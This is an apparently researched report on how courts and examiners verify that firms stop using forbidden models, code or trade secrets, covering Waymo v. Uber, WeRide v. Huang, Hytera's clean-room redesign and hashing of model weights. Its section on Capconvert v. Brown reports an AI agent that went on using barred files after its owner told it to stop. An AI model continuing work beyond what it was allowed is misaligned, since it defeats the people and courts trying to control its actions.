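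Those records would be less conclusive than they seem, because they depend on how the user accessed the model. The last row of the table below follows the California court's findings, and the other rows are inferences from how companies sell access.

| Route to Claude | What Anthropic could probably confirm | What its records would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor's own account | When the account closed, and any requests after the deadline | Which requests were for defense work |
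| Account with a cloud platform or reseller | The platform's total usage | Which of the platform's customers sent the requests |
| Vendor's product that calls Claude | The vendor's total usage | Which of the vendor's customers the requests served |
| Employee's personal account | That the account exists | Who employs the user, unless the sign-up details reveal it |
| Claude Gov on a partner's platform | Little about actual use | How the Pentagon uses the model |

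Claude Gov is a version of Claude for national security users, and the Pentagon had accessed it through partners' platforms since March 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic "does not have direct visibility" into how the Pentagon uses it. Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores. An investigator could perhaps use this log, but would have to get it from the government or its partners.

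An investigator who relied on Anthropic's records alone would miss a contractor that used Claude through a reseller, and could raise a false alarm over one that kept its account open for civilian work, which the law allows. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in keeping its customers, so an investigator would want the cloud platforms' billing records as well. With both sets of records, a firm would find it fairly hard to hide heavy use through accounts in its own name. Detecting use through another vendor's product would still require that vendor's cooperation.

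### When the supplier stops everyone

The government's June 2026 directive on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 instead put the duty on the supplier. It barred foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using the models. Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It had 90 minutes to do so, according to an Axios headline that Perez cites.

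The shutdown was much easier to check than the contractors' certifications. Anyone with an account could try Fable 5 and see that it no longer worked. Customers didn't have to search their systems or sign anything, and a product that secretly relied on the model would presumably have stopped working too, or switched to another model. Outsiders couldn't see, however, whether foreign employees inside Anthropic still had access. Another drawback was that Americans, whom the directive did not cover, also lost the models.

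The Pentagon couldn't easily have used the same method to enforce its ban. Anthropic had no way to tell which requests came from foreigners, and it would have at least as much trouble telling which ones were for defense contracts. Withdrawing Claude from everyone would have gone far beyond what the law allowed. It also might not have affected Claude Gov, since the California court found that Anthropic has no backdoor access to its technology once it is running in a national security system. Removing it from those systems was up to the Pentagon and its partners.

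### The Huawei precedent

Before 2026 the government had reserved the supply chain risk label for companies from adversary countries, such as the Chinese equipment maker Huawei, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Pentagon formally designates Anthropic as supply-chain risk*. The Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of 2019 set up a program to reimburse smaller American telephone and internet carriers for removing, replacing and disposing of Huawei equipment in their networks. Carriers that take the money must report their progress every 90 days and file a final certification. The Act also requires the Federal Communications Commission, which runs the program, to audit the payments and carry out random field investigations to check whether carriers are doing the work.

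The Huawei program also ends with a signature, but the signer knows that an inspector may visit. Inspection suits this kind of ban because a radio unit is a physical object with a serial number and a known site, so an inspector can see whether it's gone. Reimbursement helps too, because a carrier has to itemize what it removed before it can claim the cost.

Something similar could happen with Claude on a small scale. Mayer Brown notes that contractors may be able to recover the cost of replacing it through contract adjustments, and advises them to document the technical impact and extra labor. Those claims would give the Pentagon a more detailed account of what contractors removed than a ticked box does, although a firm seeking payment has an incentive to exaggerate the work. Removing Claude leaves no empty bracket to inspect, so the nearest equivalent to a field inspection would be an examiner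 going through the contractor's source code, access keys and network logs.

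## What can a forensic examination of computers and code show?

Trade secret lawyers have long used examiners of this kind. When an engineer leaves for a rival with a drive full of files, the former employer wants to know where the files went and whether the rival is using them. A forensic examination can often show where the files went. It is much less able to show whether the rival is using them, and courts have mostly had to infer that.

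### How a neutral examiner works

A neutral examiner is an expert whom a court appoints, or both sides choose, to inspect computers or code and report the findings without passing on either side's secrets. The work starts with a written protocol. According to JD Supra's *Litigating Trade Secret Cases*, the protocol should name the examiner and specify who pays, what the examiner may search, how to handle privileged and confidential material, and when to report. Garrie (2022), in *To Catch a Trade Secret Thief With Forensic Neutrals*, adds that the examiner can write the protocol and make sure people follow it. For an AI company, the scope matters most, because a protocol that covers the laptops but not the training servers would leave out the servers where the weights are most likely to be stored.

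The examiner first images each device, copying the entire disk bit for bit, including areas the computer treats as empty. A hash of the image lets anyone check later whether it has changed. The examiner then works on the image instead of the original.

If the plaintiff supplies hashes of its own files, software can compare them with every file on the image. A match is close to conclusive proof that the file is there, even if it has been renamed. Keyword searches can find edited copies and emails about them, but they also return much irrelevant material and miss anything that uses different words. To compare source code, examiners use software to find matching passages, then read the code for shared structure and mistakes. An identical pointless error in both programs is good evidence of copying, because two teams seldom make the same one independently.

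Records of access and transfer often outlast the files themselves. Steinmeyer (2024), in *Trade Secrets Litigation*, lists the usual places to look, including personal email, cloud storage accounts, office entry records, and the traces that USB devices leave on a computer. Deleting a file commonly removes only the computer's pointer to it, and the contents stay on the disk until something overwrites them, though modern solid-state drives tend to clear them sooner. Even when the contents are gone, an examiner may be able to tell that someone wiped the disk, and on what day.

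These records are a good check on sworn statements. Perkins Coie (2024) gives the example of an employee who swears that she copied files in bulk because she regularly works from home. An examiner can list the documents she opened on her personal computer over the past year and count how many were for work. Similarly, if a firm certifies under oath that it has deleted a model, an examiner could check whether any machine opened the file after that date.

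### Keeping one copy and purging the rest

Courts often forbid a defendant to use or destroy prohibited files, so the files can't always be deleted as soon as an examiner finds them. While a case is running, they are evidence of what the defendant took, and if an appeals court reverses the order, the defendant may want its property back. A 2019 injunction against AllRide, a self-driving car start-up, barred it from using a rival's alleged trade secrets and from deleting or altering anything related to them.

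A firm can purge forbidden files without losing evidence if an examiner quarantines a copy first. The examiner images the machines, encrypts one copy of the files and stores it offline. The firm then purges its laptops, servers, backups and cloud accounts, and the examiner searches them again. Purging first would erase the traces of who had used the files. The examiner destroys the sealed copy when the court allows it. Lawyers call the clean-up forensic remediation, and Cooley (2025) lists it as a remedy in the program of a session for judges and forensic experts.

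The sealed copy of an AI model is a complete working model, so it matters who can open it. A court could split the encryption key between the examiner and the opposing party so that neither can open the copy alone. The examination also creates more copies, since every image of a server that holds the weights includes them. A duty to preserve evidence may also stop a firm from overwriting old backups, so Calder's forgotten backup at the cloud supplier could survive. The Legal Executive Institute (2017) says that completely removing a trade secret from a company's systems is very hard.

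### Waymo v. Uber

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, sued Uber in February 2017. In *Waymo LLC v. Uber Technologies, Inc* (2017), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described what the engineer Anthony Levandowski did before he left Waymo. On December 11, 2015, he installed software on his work laptop to access Waymo's design files and downloaded more than 14,000 of them, totaling 9.7 gigabytes. Three days later he attached a portable storage device to the laptop for about eight hours. On December 18 he reformatted the laptop, which wiped it. He resigned in January 2016, and Uber bought his new company that August for about $680 million. A Google security engineer discovered the downloads around October, about ten months after they happened.

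Waymo therefore had strong evidence that the files were taken, but little evidence that Uber had used them. Some of that evidence came from an email about Uber that a supplier sent to a Waymo employee by mistake in December 2016. The attached drawings showed a circuit board that Waymo thought closely resembled its own design. Uber replied that searches of its servers for particular terms had found none of the 14,000 files.

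Judge William Alsup was not reassured, because the two sides disagreed about whether the searches were adequate and Levandowski could keep the files on his own devices and consult them whenever he liked. Alsup wrote that such misuse "might be virtually untraceable", since Uber could attribute any breakthrough to independent work or to Levandowski's brilliance. Levandowski declined to answer most questions, citing his constitutional right not to incriminate himself.

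Alsup's order of May 11, 2017, required Uber to take Levandowski off all work on LiDAR, the laser sensors that help self-driving cars see, and to use all its authority to get the files returned by May 31. Uber's lawyers and their experts could keep the copies they needed for the defense. The order did not forbid Uber to use the disputed technology. Waymo had claimed 121 trade secrets, not all of which qualified, and Alsup thought that even a narrower ban would be out of proportion to what Waymo had shown so far.

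Uber also had to account for the files under oath by June 23. It had to name everyone who had seen or heard any part of them and trace the chain of people who had held each copy. The order required Uber to "do more than query servers with term searches" and to interview staff. Uber had to log every communication in which Levandowski had mentioned LiDAR to a colleague, supplier or consultant. Waymo's lawyers and one expert could inspect Uber's continuing LiDAR work, including source code. A special master, a person the judge appoints to supervise part of a case, was to verify compliance and visit Uber's premises.

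This is far more than the FTC asked of Everalbum. An account that names people and dates gives investigators many more ways to contradict it, for instance with an access log or testimony from one of the people named, whereas they can contradict a sworn statement that "we deleted it" only by finding a copy.

The companies settled in February 2018, which NDTV reports abruptly ended a jury trial. Uber agreed to give Waymo shares worth about $245 million, and the two companies jointly hired an independent software expert to ensure that Uber's vehicles did not misappropriate Waymo's intellectual property. Uber disclosed in a November 2019 quarterly filing that the expert had made "adverse findings as to certain functions in our autonomous vehicle software" (quoted in 9to5Google (2019) and Silicon UK's *Uber Still Using Waymo Technology*). The findings were final, and Uber expected to have to pay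 a license fee or redesign the software.

Silicon UK's headline goes further than the filing. Uber did not disclose how many functions were involved, what test the expert had applied, or whether its engineers had copied code or rebuilt something from memory. Waymo told Engadget that the findings "further confirm" its allegations. According to a correction in Engadget's *Uber may have to pay Waymo or redesign its self-driving software*, the disclosure was unrelated to the criminal case against Levandowski, which concerned the files he had taken. The findings therefore do not prove that the 14,000 files were still in use.

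Even so, the episode is a strong argument for continued access to code after a case ends. Uber disclosed the findings 21 months after the settlement and almost two and a half years after the deadline for returning the files. Returning every file would not have removed a function already in Uber's software, and a single review in February 2018 would have missed anything Uber's engineers wrote later. Customers couldn't have spotted the problem by riding in the cars. It also helped that the findings were final, because the companies did not need another lawsuit to decide whether the expert was right.

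Access of this kind depends on who owns the code. Uber sold its self-driving unit to Aurora in 2020, according to Fortune (2025). If an examiner's right of access comes from a contract with one firm, the contract should specify what happens to that right if the firm sells the code.

### How a court inferred use in WeRide v. Huang

WeRide and AllRide were rival self-driving car companies. WeRide's head of hardware, Kun Huang, left for AllRide in August 2018. WeRide had forensic evidence that he had copied files from a work laptop to a USB device. According to the judge, quoted by Courthouse News Service, Huang deleted files from that laptop, cleared its browsing history and erased his other work computer on the same day. But WeRide had no direct proof that its code was on the USB device or that AllRide had used it.

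In March 2019, the court nevertheless found that WeRide was likely to win, and barred Huang and AllRide from using its source code, schematics and other alleged secrets. Midpage's *WeRide Corp. v. Kun Huang* summarizes the reasoning. Huang had a senior technical role at AllRide. A promotional video from October 2018 showed AllRide's car with abilities that the company seemed to have developed implausibly fast. The car's radar was also in the same unusual position as on WeRide's cars.

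Fast development would be weaker evidence of wrongdoing for AI models. A new firm can download an open-weight model and fine-tune it in a few days, so a strong product that appears suddenly may have an innocent explanation. Shared odd details would be stronger evidence. For example, if two companies' training code contained the same misspelled setting, the match would need to be explained.

After the injunction, much of the dispute was about missing evidence. AllRide had left its email server set to delete messages after 90 days until June 2019, nearly three months after the court had forbidden it to destroy evidence. In *WeRide Corp. v. Kun Huang* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California compared how many emails AllRide could recover from different months. There were between 85 and 582 for each month from July 2018 to February 2019, and between 4,116 and 8,328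 for each month from March to August 2019. The lost messages included weekly reports in which engineers named the files they had worked on.

The court appointed FTI Consulting as a neutral forensic inspector to investigate the lost emails. FTI could not determine how much AllRide had destroyed or how important the material was. It also couldn't tell whether the change to the server's settings was intentional, because AllRide's employees gave inconsistent information. An examiner can establish that records are missing, but often can't determine what they contained.

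The remaining evidence was also hard to interpret. AllRide handed over what it said was the code from the car in the video, but WeRide's expert concluded that this code could not do what the car had done. AllRide's expert compared it with the code in the company's storage and found that they matched. He also saw no sign that anyone had tampered with the logs kept by Git, a program that records who changed which file and when. These findings were evidence that AllRide had not altered the code before giving it to WeRide, but they could not establish what the car had been running in October 2018. AllRide attributed the difference between the code and the car's behavior to separate files of route coordinates, which it had not kept.

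This problem is worse for AI products, because the code that runs a model may look identical whichever weights it loads. An examiner who sees only the code can't tell which model a customer is getting, so the examination has to include the weights and the settings files.

Timestamps were also hard to interpret. Huang had to surrender his devices by March 26, 2019, and WeRide's forensic expert found 1,279 source code files on his AllRide laptop that someone had apparently created or modified in the two days before the deadline. The dates suggested last-minute tampering, but the files were publicly available code for Arduino, a hobby electronics system, and some other files on the laptop had dates in the future. Experts for both sides agreed that the code on the laptop did not work, which could fit either tampering or clutter.

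In April 2020 the court ordered a default against AllRide, Huang, and WeRide's former chief executive, who had gone on to run AllRide. This meant they lost without a trial. According to the law firm Winston & Strawn, AllRide had largely eliminated its ability to defend itself by destroying its own emails. The companies had settled by May 2020, according to another firm, Crowell & Moring (2020), so no jury decided whether AllRide had used WeRide's code.

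The ruling suggests that an order against an AI model should also require the firm to preserve its records. In deciding whether AllRide had destroyed evidence, the court applied the ordinary civil standard of "more likely than not" rather than the higher standard for contempt, so a regulator that cannot prove a firm used a model may still be able to prove that it deleted the logs. Carelessness is not enough, however. Under the federal rule on lost electronic evidence, a court may end a case over the loss only if the party intended to deprive its opponent of the information. AllRide had also disobeyed a direct order, which gave the court a separate ground for ending the case.

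### The AI agent that kept working

An AI agent, a program that uses a model to carry out tasks with little supervision, can keep using forbidden files after its owner tells it to stop. This happened in *Capconvert v. Brown*. Capconvert, a search marketing agency, sued its former employee Benjamin Brown and his new company, Signyl, in 2026. It obtained a temporary restraining order, a short-term injunction available early in a case, which barred them from using Capconvert's information or any bots developed, trained or prompted with it.

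According to Faegre Drinker's *Defendants’ AI Agent’s Actions Expose Them to Sanctions* (2026), Brown then admitted that his agents had continued to use Capconvert's information. He said he had told the agent to "Stop working" and "DISABLE ALL CRONS" (scheduled jobs), but that a background process had kept running. On July 28 a magistrate judge found that the defendants had violated the order and that Brown's distinction between his own conduct and his agent's "rings hollow". The judge also criticized him for making a technical argument about compliance while admitting he had no technical expertise. The defendants must also explain why they should not be held in contempt for resisting a forensic examination of one of Brown's devices.

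The legal scholar Tushnet, in *a bot maybe accessed a former employer’s trade secrets*, describes a document in the record from earlier in the case, apparently an instruction to an AI agent, according to which the agent had broken its most important rule on February 26 and this had "nearly destroyed Ben's career". Another bot allegedly disputed that the agent had accessed anything. Neither bot's account is good evidence, since models can produce fluent descriptions of things that never happened. Logs from the server that held Capconvert's files would be better evidence, provided that the server recorded each request.

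The practical lesson is to cut off an agent's access instead of asking it to stop. Brown could have revoked the agent's passwords and access keys and shut down the machine it ran on. An examiner could then have tried the old keys, confirmed that the server refused them, and checked its log for later requests. It also helped Capconvert that the order expressly named bots. Where an order doesn't, the outcome is less predictable. In October 2026, Nealon's *Protecting Trade Secrets When AI Agents Go Rogue* still described court guidance on liability for agents' actions as uncertain.

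AI systems also create new records for examiners to read. In November 2026 Dorsia, a hospitality platform, sued a former senior engineer, alleging that he used a company-paid Claude account to plan a move to a rival. According to Law360's *App Says Ex-Engineer Stole Secrets, Used AI To Plan Move*, Dorsia also alleges that he ignored the chatbot's warning that he would be "toast" if he took confidential information. If Dorsia is right, the chat history shows his intentions more plainly than any access log could. The company could access it only because it paid for the account.

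### Searching for a model's weights

Suppose a neutral examiner has an order to find every copy of Calder's model. The examiner computes a hash of the original weights file and searches everywhere else for files with the same hash. This would find the cloud backup if Calder remembers the account. But a hash depends on every bit of a file, so changing a single weight produces a completely different hash. Saving the same weights in another file format would also defeat the search.

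A better method is to hash each layer of the network separately, using only the numbers and ignoring how the file stores them. The table compares the two methods.

| What Calder did to the file | Hash of the whole file | Separate hash of each layer |
|---|---|---|
| Renamed or moved it | Match | Match |
| Saved the same numbers in another format | No match | Match |
| Fine-tuned it through a small add-on file, leaving the original unchanged | Match on the original | Match on the original |
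| Fine-tuned only the last few layers | No match | Match on the other layers |
| Fine-tuned every layer | No match | No match |
| Compressed it to 4 bits per weight | No match | Match only on parts left uncompressed |
| Encrypted it | No match | No match without the key |
| Distilled it into a smaller model | No match | No match |

Both methods produce almost no false alarms when they compare whole files or large layers, but they miss a great deal, so failing to find a match is poor evidence that Calder has no derivative model. Statistical comparison of the weights can be better at detecting fine-tuned models, though using it to prove that one model was derived from another raises further questions.

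Keyword searches are nearly useless on a model's weights, which contain only numbers. They work better on the accompanying material, such as layer names, the settings file and the scripts that load the model. Investigators can also search by size, since few other things on an engineer's laptop take up as much space as a 140-gigabyte model. Compressing the weights from 16 bits each to 4 would shrink that model to about 35 gigabytes, which is still conspicuous, but someone could split it into many smaller files to make it harder to spot.

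The model is about fourteen times as large as everything Levandowski downloaded, but a portable drive that writes one gigabyte per second could store all of the model in less than two and a half minutes. The copy might leave a record that someone connected a drive and opened the file. Once someone has taken the drive away, though, the examiner can only ask for it. Huang returned one of the three USB devices that WeRide traced to his shared work laptop and said that he knew nothing about the other two.

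An AI company's storage can also be too large to image in full. Reading one petabyte (a million gigabytes) at one gigabyte per second takes more than eleven days. Examiners can use many machines at once, but they will probably have to hash files in place and image only the computers that look suspicious. They then depend more on Calder's administrators, who control the accounts and know where everything is.

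### Looking for a forbidden technique

A ban on a technique requires different evidence. Suppose the court forbids Calder to distill models from a competitor's model. The finished weights may reveal little about whether it has done so, because two models can behave alike after quite different training. The training code and records are likely to be more informative.

The examiner and the parties must first agree on what the technique looks like in code. In this case it might be any training run that uses the competitor's outputs as examples to imitate. The examiner can then search Calder's code, including old versions, for scripts that collect those outputs or train on them. Finding such a script does not prove that anyone ran it. Many public software libraries include distillation functions, and an engineer may have written the script for an experiment that never happened.

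Job logs can connect the code to an actual run. Training runs on shared clusters of chips, and the software that allocates the chips generally records who started a job, when, on how many chips and for how long. Many teams also use experiment trackers, programs that save the settings, data sources and error rates of each run. If the tracker lists a dataset of the competitor's answers, and the job log records that the run lasted nine days and produced the model Calder now sells, the case against Calder is strong. It would be stronger if the competitor's billing records included the requests that produced the answers.

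Calder controls most of these records, so an examiner should look for disagreements among them. WeRide compared AllRide's Git logs with documents from Huang's devices. The documents named two workers as "owners" of a pedestrian detection feature that was at least 80 percent complete, but the logs contained no substantive work on it by either of them. WeRide concluded that code was missing, while AllRide answered that the two were interns who had made only minor changes. A disagreement like this justifies more questions but doesn't prove that code is missing.

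Git also makes later tampering easier to detect. It identifies each saved version by a hash computed partly from the previous version's identifier, so changing an old entry changes every identifier after it. Calder could still rewrite the whole history and present a consistent new one, which this check would expose only if someone outside the company had kept an earlier identifier. If Calder had to give the examiner its latest identifier on the day of the order, any later rewriting of older entries would be obvious. This would take little effort, but it would protect only what was in Git by then, and not, for example, a script that an engineer ran from a private notebook on rented chips.

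Calder might instead admit that its old model used the technique but say that it has since built a new one without it. The examiner would then need records of how Calder built the new model, and would have to decide whether people who knew the old model could have built the new one without drawing on it. The same question arose when Motorola challenged redesigned radios made by its rival Hytera.

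## Does rebuilding a product from scratch prove that the old capability is gone?

A well-documented rebuild can show that a new product takes little or nothing from the old one. It isn't evidence that the firm has stopped running the old one. It also doesn't show compliance with an order that bans an ability, since a new model trained on lawful data may have the same ability. Firms still have a strong reason to rebuild, because it lets them keep selling. Hytera said that it had redesigned its radios in a "clean room", but almost four years after the redesigned radios launched, a judge concluded that they were substantially the old product.

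### How a clean room works

In a clean-room rebuild, one team studies the original product and writes a specification of what the replacement must do. A reviewer, often a lawyer working with an outside engineer, removes anything that reveals protected material. A second team, whose members have never seen the original, builds the product from the specification alone and sends any questions to the reviewer in writing.

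Deciding what may go into the specification takes judgment. "The radio must change channels within 50 milliseconds" describes a function, but "Keep the channels in a sorted table and start searching from the middle" gives the builders part of a design. If that design is the secret, the specification has disclosed it to them despite the clean room.

The firm also has to keep records of who had worked on the original and who could open which server, along with each draft of the specification and every message between the teams. An examiner can check these against each other, but they can't rule out unrecorded conversations.

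In *NEC v. Intel* (1989), an American court considered a clean room that served as a control experiment. Intel had accused NEC of copying its microcode, the low-level instructions built into a processor. NEC had an outside engineer write microcode for the same job without seeing Intel's. The result resembled Intel's code in many of the same places as NEC's did, which suggested that the job itself required the similarities, and the court found no infringement.

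*Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992) is closer to an order to stop. A programmer whom Altai had hired from Computer Associates brought source code with him and used it in about 30 percent of an Altai program. After Computer Associates sued, Altai locked up the copied code, excluded the programmer from the project, and had eight others rewrite the affected parts. A federal appeals court agreed that the rewritten program did not infringe copyright, although Altai still owed damages for the earlier version. But the court sent a separate trade secret claim back to the trial court. Rewriting code can end copyright infringement because copyright protects the way a programmer wrote something, but a trade secret can be the design itself, which a complete rewrite may still use.

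### What Hytera did

Motorola spent decades developing its digital two-way radios. Hytera, a Chinese competitor, hired three Motorola engineers, two of whom took more than 10,000 technical documents with them. In February 2020 a jury found that Hytera had stolen Motorola's trade secrets and infringed its copyrights. Judge Charles Norgle declined to ban the radios, partly because of the pandemic. Instead, he ordered Hytera to pay $80.32 for each radio and $378.16 for each repeater (a device that relays radio signals) it continued to sell.

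Hytera began a redesign that spring and launched the new radios, the H-Series, in Europe in October 2021. At the American launch two months later, its representatives said they had redesigned the radios "from the ground up" in a clean room. Hytera paid no royalties on them. After a week-long hearing about how Hytera had built the H-Series, the judge who took over the case held the company in contempt for not paying the royalties (Pacold, 2025, *Memorandum Opinion and Order*).

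About 100 Hytera engineers took part, under two outside experts, Andy Grimmett and Cameron McDonald. The table follows Pacold's account of the teams.

| Team | Job | Exposure to the old product |
|---|---|---|
| External review | Chose what to remove and reviewed the new code | Grimmett had been Hytera's expert at the trial |
| Cleanup | Deleted suspect code and fitted in outside substitutes | Several members had worked on the old radios |
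| Specification | Wrote requirements for new modules | Some members had seen Motorola's secrets |
| Development | Wrote new modules from those requirements | Kept apart from the exposed engineers |
| Integration and testing | Assembled the finished code | Some members had worked on the old radios |

Only the Development Team worked in anything like a strict clean room, and it wrote code only where Hytera could not delete a suspect part or find a substitute. Hytera based the rest of the H-Series on its own unreleased code, called Gen 2. Grimmett conceded at the hearing that Gen 2 was "not clean" and that Motorola's trade secrets had influenced it. McDonald testified that Hytera did not start from scratch. Another of Hytera's experts called the method a "hybrid" and agreed that it fell short of his gold standard, a redesign of the whole product from scratch.

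Pacold accepted, for the sake of argument, that a clean room needs some people who know the forbidden material, but she objected that their knowledge had reached the new product. The Cleanup Team wrote new code to connect the substitutes to the rest of the product. Engineers with long experience of the old radios wrote the instructions for the isolated team. The old code stayed on a server that members of three teams could open, although how much they used it remained uncertain.

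Supervision was weak too. McDonald was never at Hytera during the redesign and testified that he saw only "the end product". Grimmett had told Hytera to quarantine a spreadsheet of radio tests that Motorola had identified at trial, yet a later H-Series document contained similar test settings. Grimmett admitted that the teams appeared to have kept information they were supposed to remove. A reviewer who sees only finished code can't tell who wrote it or what they were looking at when they wrote it.

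### Half a million deleted lines

Hytera's most impressive evidence was the scale of the changes. By its count, it removed more than 500,000 of the 1.3 million lines of code in Gen 2 and added more than 300,000. It also said it had replaced two modules with one new module that the isolated team designed.

Motorola's expert Stephen Wicker compared the old and new code and found that many edits did not change how it worked. Hytera had renamed functions, moved code within files, and rearranged data into simpler structures that did the same job. Some of the deleted lines were only the "revision history", programmers' notes on earlier changes. Wicker called this an attempt to hide the use of the old code, and Pacold agreed that many of the changes were "merely cosmetic".

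A planning spreadsheet from March 2020 also listed at least eight features, including the overall architecture, that Hytera did not plan to rewrite. Hytera replied that the spreadsheet dated from the first week of an 18-month project. That objection would be reasonable if the spreadsheet were the only evidence, but Pacold also had the finished code and Grimmett's testimony, and both supported the same conclusion.

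A count of changed lines is therefore poor evidence of a rebuild, and so would be a count of changed weights after fine-tuning.

### The "substantially like" test

Norgle's order listed about 41 products but not the H-Series, so Pacold had to decide whether the order covered it too. She asked whether the H-Series was "substantially like" the listed radios, a standard from an earlier Motorola case about display monitors. In that case, 60 to 70 percent of the circuits in the old and new monitors were identical and the rest did equivalent work, so changes to the casing and mounting made no difference. Pacold did not adopt the two-step patent test from the TiVo case, though she found its reasoning helpful.

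The test allows evidence about both the product and the process that produced it. The product is judged by how far it does the same things in the same way, in the features that led to the original ruling. In Pacold's view, Hytera's process counted heavily against it because starting from Gen 2 preserved the head start Hytera had gained by theft. Even where the engineers found new solutions, they already knew from Motorola's work which problems to solve.

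Similarity proves more when the secret is broad. Pacold contrasted Hytera's case with one about printing inks, in which the secrets were only the precise proportions of publicly known ingredients. An appeals court held that similarity was not enough in that case, because a chemist could have arrived at a similar ink from public information and his own skill. Motorola's secrets ranged from individual modules to its entire source code, which made an innocent resemblance much less likely.

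In AI cases, similarity is weak evidence if the prohibited item is one dataset among thousands, and better evidence if it is a whole model with unusual design choices.

### Who had to prove it, and how long it took

Motorola had to prove contempt by clear and convincing evidence. In 2022 it had tried to avoid this burden by asking Norgle to add the H-Series to the list, arguing that Hytera had produced no evidence that the new radios were clean. Norgle refused, calling it improper to make Hytera disprove an allegation that nobody had yet proved.

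Motorola therefore needed evidence from inside a product whose source code it could not see. In a separate patent case against Hytera, it learned enough about the H-Series to ask for contempt proceedings in February 2024. By then the radios had been on sale for 28 months, and the ruling took another 18 months. Hytera sold hundreds of thousands of H-Series units between the launch and early 2024 alone.

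Motorola still had to prove the breach, but gaps in Hytera's records hurt Hytera's case. Grimmett had testified at the trial that none of the claimed secrets were secret. He said he had set this view aside for the redesign, but he never explained his new analysis in writing, so Pacold could judge it only by what he had told Hytera to remove. She also resolved a gap in the sales data against Hytera. A firm that rebuilds a product under a court order would do well to write down its reasons at the time.

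A 1983 case that Pacold discussed suggests a quicker procedure. A court had barred a contact lens company from using certain chemical compounds, and its order let the company ask permission for anything it thought the ban did not cover. The company asked about three new compounds, and the court refused. A similar clause for AI would require Calder to submit its replacement model and training records before release. Any delay would cost Calder sales, so it would have a reason to keep good records and hand them over promptly.

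### Hytera's defense and the appeal

Hytera's case was stronger than its marketing. It argued that Motorola's secrets lay in specific implementations rather than general ideas, which is largely how Motorola's own witnesses had described them at trial. Hytera had also developed much software that Motorola never accused it of stealing, and Grimmett said that starting again would have meant discarding that work too. Even Wicker acknowledged that Gen 2 was "light years away" from the code for Hytera's older chip. Law360's *Motorola Solutions, Inc. et al v. Hytera Communications Corporation Ltd. et al* records Hytera's claim to have redesigned its products "module by module, line by line".

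Hytera's legal argument may be its best one. Norgle had refused to list the H-Series in the 2022 order and had rejected wording that would have covered any product based on Motorola's secrets, so Hytera could say it had followed the order as written. Pacold answered that Norgle had seen no evidence about the H-Series and was only declining to rule on it in advance. That is plausible, but a firm could have read the order differently, and contempt requires a clear command. It didn't help that Hytera had secretly asked a court in Shenzhen to declare the H-Series lawful.

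Pacold ordered Hytera to pay about $70 million in royalties and interest. The court later added $31 million, according to Motorola Solutions' *Commitments and Contingencies*. Critical Comms' *Hytera continues to use Motorola's trade secrets, court finds* reports that Hytera must also pay on future H-Series sales. Hytera appealed, and at the hearing on July 1, 2026, the judges "seemed unsure" that the finding was correct, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Questions Contempt On Hytera Radio Redesign*. The ruling was still under appeal in early August. By then, Hytera had reported owing about $116 million on the H-Series, according to The Critical Communications Review's *Motorola Solutions Recovers $232 Million From Hytera as Landmark Trade Secret Case* (2026).

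If the appeals court decides the order was too narrow to cover the H-Series, Hytera would escape the contempt finding without having shown that its clean room worked. The evidence about Gen 2 and the mixed teams would count just as strongly against the claim of a ground-up redesign.

### Clean hands, tainted code

People who have never seen the original can still end up with a product that contains it. ClearOne, which makes conferencing equipment, sued its competitor WideBand over secret audio software called the Honeybee Code. WideBand had licensed a version to another company, Biamp. Campbell, the judge in *ClearOne Communications v. Chiang et al* (2009), wrote that Biamp received only machine-readable code and never had access to the source code of either program. The jury still found that Biamp had misappropriated a trade secret, and Campbell found that the licensed code contained or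 was substantially derived from Honeybee.

Biamp licensed the software rather than rebuilding it, so ClearOne's case does not test a clean room. It is still a useful warning for AI companies, which routinely build on models they did not train. Calder could give an entirely new team an open-weight model that a third party had distilled from the prohibited one, and every member could truthfully swear that they had never seen Calder's old weights.

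### A clean room for a model

Training a model from random weights is the equivalent of writing a program from an empty file. Software generates the weights from a seed, a single number that determines all of them, so an examiner who has the seed can regenerate the starting weights and compare them with the organization's. Continuing from one of the old model's checkpoints would repeat Hytera's mistake with Gen 2.

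Calder would also have to log its training data, ideally with the hash and source of every file. It should also check smaller parts such as the tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces a model reads. A tokenizer is built from statistics about a body of text. If that text included prohibited data, an order covering anything derived from the data might cover the tokenizer too.

Keeping the old model's outputs out of the new model's training is probably the hardest part. Distillation is the obvious route, but Calder may also have used the old model to rewrite web pages, discard bad documents, or score the new model's answers during training. Its customer support logs are full of the old model's replies, and if customers posted those replies online, ordinary web data will contain some of them. Calder could use only text collected before the old model's release, but then the replacement would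 know nothing recent. A court might more sensibly forbid deliberate use and accept traces that Calder could not reasonably have found.

Whether Calder also needs new staff depends on what the order protects. If the problem was unlawfully collected photos, the same engineers can train a new model on lawful ones, because what they know about training did not come from the photos. If the problem was a stolen method, the engineers may know which settings work and which experiments failed, and that knowledge would give the replacement the kind of head start that Pacold objected to.

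The speed of the work can expose a false claim. Motorola's expert thought 18 months was very fast for a redesign, but that was a matter of opinion. For a model, the time can be roughly calculated, because training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, or piece of text, in the training data. If Calder trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens, it needs about 5.9 × 10²³ operations, which would take 17 days on a thousand chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. If Calder says that it did this on those chips in three days, either the model did not start from random weights or some other part of the account is wrong.

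### When an AI tool does the rebuilding

An AI coding tool makes it harder to say that the builders never saw the original. The tool's training data may have included the original, and Calder usually can't check this because suppliers seldom disclose exactly which code their models were trained on. Or someone may have given the tool the old files while it worked. Calder can prevent this by running the tool in an empty workspace and logging everything it opens.

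A dispute over chardet, a free program that detects a text file's character encoding, raised both problems in March 2026. Its maintainer, Dan Blanchard, used Anthropic's Claude to rewrite it and released the new version under a more permissive license. The original author, Mark Pilgrim, objected that Blanchard knew the old code well, so the rewrite was not a clean-room one. Blanchard agreed there had been no strict separation, but argued that separation is only a means of producing independent code. He had started in an empty repository and told Claude not to use the old code, and a comparison tool found very little overlap between the versions.

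Blanchard's argument is reasonable for copyright, where the main question is whether the new code copies the old, because the comparison is direct evidence on that point. The argument would be much less persuasive in a trade secret case like Motorola's, where differently worded code could still use the secret design. Chardet's old code was also public, so Claude had quite possibly learned from it in training, whatever Blanchard told it.

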